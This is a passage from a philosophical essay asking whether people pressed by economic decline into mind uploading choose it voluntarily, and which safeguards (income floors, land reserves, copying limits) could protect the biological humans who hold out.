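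On this view, only some of the people who upload under economic pressure do so voluntarily. A man who has longed to upload since childhood does so voluntarily, even if refusing would have left him destitute, but his sister does not if she uploads only because her town has lost its last doctor. Neither counting consent forms nor measuring how bad biological life had become would show how many people were like him and how many were like her, because that depends partly on what each person would have done if biological life had stayed good.

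Olsaretti's account fits the pressed case best. Nozick's mainly addresses whether a particular person violated the holdouts' rights. Even if no one did, the sister may still have uploaded against her will in every ordinary sense. Cohen's account explains how a whole group can lose options, but it does not by itself distinguish the sister from her delighted brother.

### The comparison with ordinary work

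One objection is that this makes far too much of life unfree. Most people work because they need the money. Many own a car only because the shops moved to the edge of town, or a smartphone only because their bank closed its branch. If the sister's upload is not voluntary, perhaps these choices aren't either, and the complaint about uploading is just a complaint about living in a society that changes.

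Cohen would accept much of this, since he believed that workers really are forced to work. Olsaretti can accept less of it, because her standard requires only an acceptable alternative, not an ideal one. A nurse who dislikes her hospital but could find decent work at another has an acceptable alternative. Someone with no savings whose only job offer is dangerous may take it because he has no acceptable alternative, and it doesn't seem absurd to call that choice involuntary.

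A choice can be involuntary and still be valid. A man with a burst appendix agrees to surgery because the alternative is death, yet his surgeon should operate and he owes her the fee. Similarly, a clinic that honestly informs the sister and then uploads her does not necessarily wrong her, since turning her away would only send her back to a town without a doctor. Any complaint she has is mainly against whoever could have kept a doctor there at reasonable cost and didn't.

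A lack of alternatives is also more serious for uploading than for cars or phones. A driver can sell his car if the town builds a tram line, but the sister can't undo a destructive scan. Uploading also changes the conditions under which she does everything, whereas a phone is one object in its owner's life. And if uploading turns out to be death, the pressure will have pushed her into losing her life, which no employer may ordinarily demand. The more someone could lose by a choice and the harder it is to undo, the better her alternatives should be before other people treat her consent as settling the matter.

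### What might keep the choice free

An income floor is the most direct remedy, and it works in the tipping example, but copying could ruin it. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that if digital minds have as good a claim to a basic income as humans do, fast-copying populations could quickly use up the money. Suppose a fixed fund pays 8 billion people $20,000 a year each, and the number of claimants doubles every year. After ten years the payment is under $20 a year. An upload might still live for a few weeks on that, but a biological person could not.

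Governments could pay biological people more than uploads because biological people need more to live on. But Shulman and Bostrom note that need can count against them, since the money that keeps one human alive for a day might keep a digital mind going for a year. They also propose that two beings with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. Under that principle, a payment only for biological people could look like discrimination. The payment would be easier to defend as compensation to people whose wages had collapsed, or as a way to keep everyone's choice about uploading open.

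Supporting biological humans might take only a tiny share of an upload economy's output. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to digital minds, and giving humans 0.01% and digital minds the rest. They argue that the last option could be nearly ideal for both sides, because digital minds would make the economy so large. If it grew ten-thousandfold, 0.01% would equal all of today's output. On these assumptions, uploads would have little excuse for letting biological life become untenable, so people pressed into uploading would have a strong complaint.

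Money alone may not buy what holdouts need, such as farmland, clean water and a livable climate. Hanson told MIT IDE that uploads would crowd into a few dense cities and leave the rest of the Earth to humans, "at least for a while". A reserve that no one could sell would last longer than private plots. In 1887 the United States began dividing Native American tribal land into individual plots and selling what it called surplus. Many owners were later allowed to sell their plots, and many did so willingly, while others lost theirs over unpaid taxes. By 1934 Native American land had fallen from 138 million acres to about 48 million.

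A right to remain biological would forbid forced uploading, but it would not be enough to stop economic competition from pressuring people to upload. The right would also have to cover the services a biological life depends on, including doctors who treat organic bodies, schools, and courts that work at human speed. These services would become very expensive per person as fewer people remained biological. Governments sometimes accept such costs, as when they run a ferry to an island with forty residents, but sometimes they pay the residents to leave.

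Limits on copying would address the cause of the low wages. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone making a new mind might first have to set aside enough money to support it, or obtain one of a fixed number of permits. People who copied themselves might also have to share one vote with their copies. These rules would infringe an upload's freedom to reproduce, but Shulman and Bostrom argue that we would accept similar limits on ourselves if people could produce a baby every few minutes from garden waste. Limits would also protect uploads from the endless work that Bostrom feared, so uploads might vote for them.

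Minimum wages for uploads and limits on copying would be hard to keep up in one country alone. Hanson told io9 that high minimum wages for uploads would put a country at a disadvantage and tempt businesses to run hidden copies, which only draconian enforcement might prevent. Copying limits would face the same problem, because a country without them could grow much faster than its neighbors and soon dominate them. Bostrom's solution was a single authority powerful enough to control competition everywhere. Sotala doubted that anyone would manage to create one, and such an authority could also become the permanent tyranny that other people fear.

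### Who would enforce the safeguards

All of these protections depend on whoever holds power. If uploads can vote and greatly outnumber biological people, democratic principles entitle them to control public spending and property law, as Shulman and Bostrom observe. An ordinary majority could then abolish the income floor or open the reserves to builders.

At first they would probably not want to, because the first uploads in the scenario are the holdouts' own parents, children and friends. Hanson thought peace would depend on such ties, and recommended letting uploads live, work and trade with everyone else. He warned especially against heavy taxes on uploads, which is in tension with his plan to tax uploads to compensate the losers.

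Uploads' ties to holdouts may weaken quickly if uploads run fast. For an upload running a thousand times faster than a brain, a promise made ten calendar years ago would be 10,000 years old, and few people feel bound by what their ancestors promised that long ago. Uploads who ran at human speed and regularly visited their relatives would be much more likely to keep their promises, so a speed limit might protect holdouts better than a constitution would.

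Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of contented digital minds who want to preserve the arrangement. With uploads, this might mean allowing only people committed to protecting holdouts to copy themselves. Shulman and Bostrom also ask whether designing minds to consent is objectionable. Holdouts would certainly object if uploads raised biological children to want uploading, so they would find it hard to defend shaping the values of uploads in much the same way.

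Holdouts could instead try to keep some leverage, such as control of the power stations that supply the upload cities. But billions of uploads would be terrified of a few million people who could switch them off, and would have every reason to build their own power stations. After that, the holdouts would depend on goodwill, as children and very old people already do. Many societies treat both groups well, but usually in part because voters were once young and expect to grow old. Uploads would likewise remember having bodies, but they would not expect to need one again.

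Safeguards would therefore be easiest to set up early, while biological people still had most of the votes and property. They would have to last as long as any biological people remained, which might be forever if holdouts had large families. If the holdouts dwindled, three elderly people might eventually be living on a reserve the size of Wales while billions of uploads wanted the land for other uses. If the uploads closed the reserve and offered the three scans at no charge, the last biological humans would upload under pressure, even if everyone before them had chosen freely.
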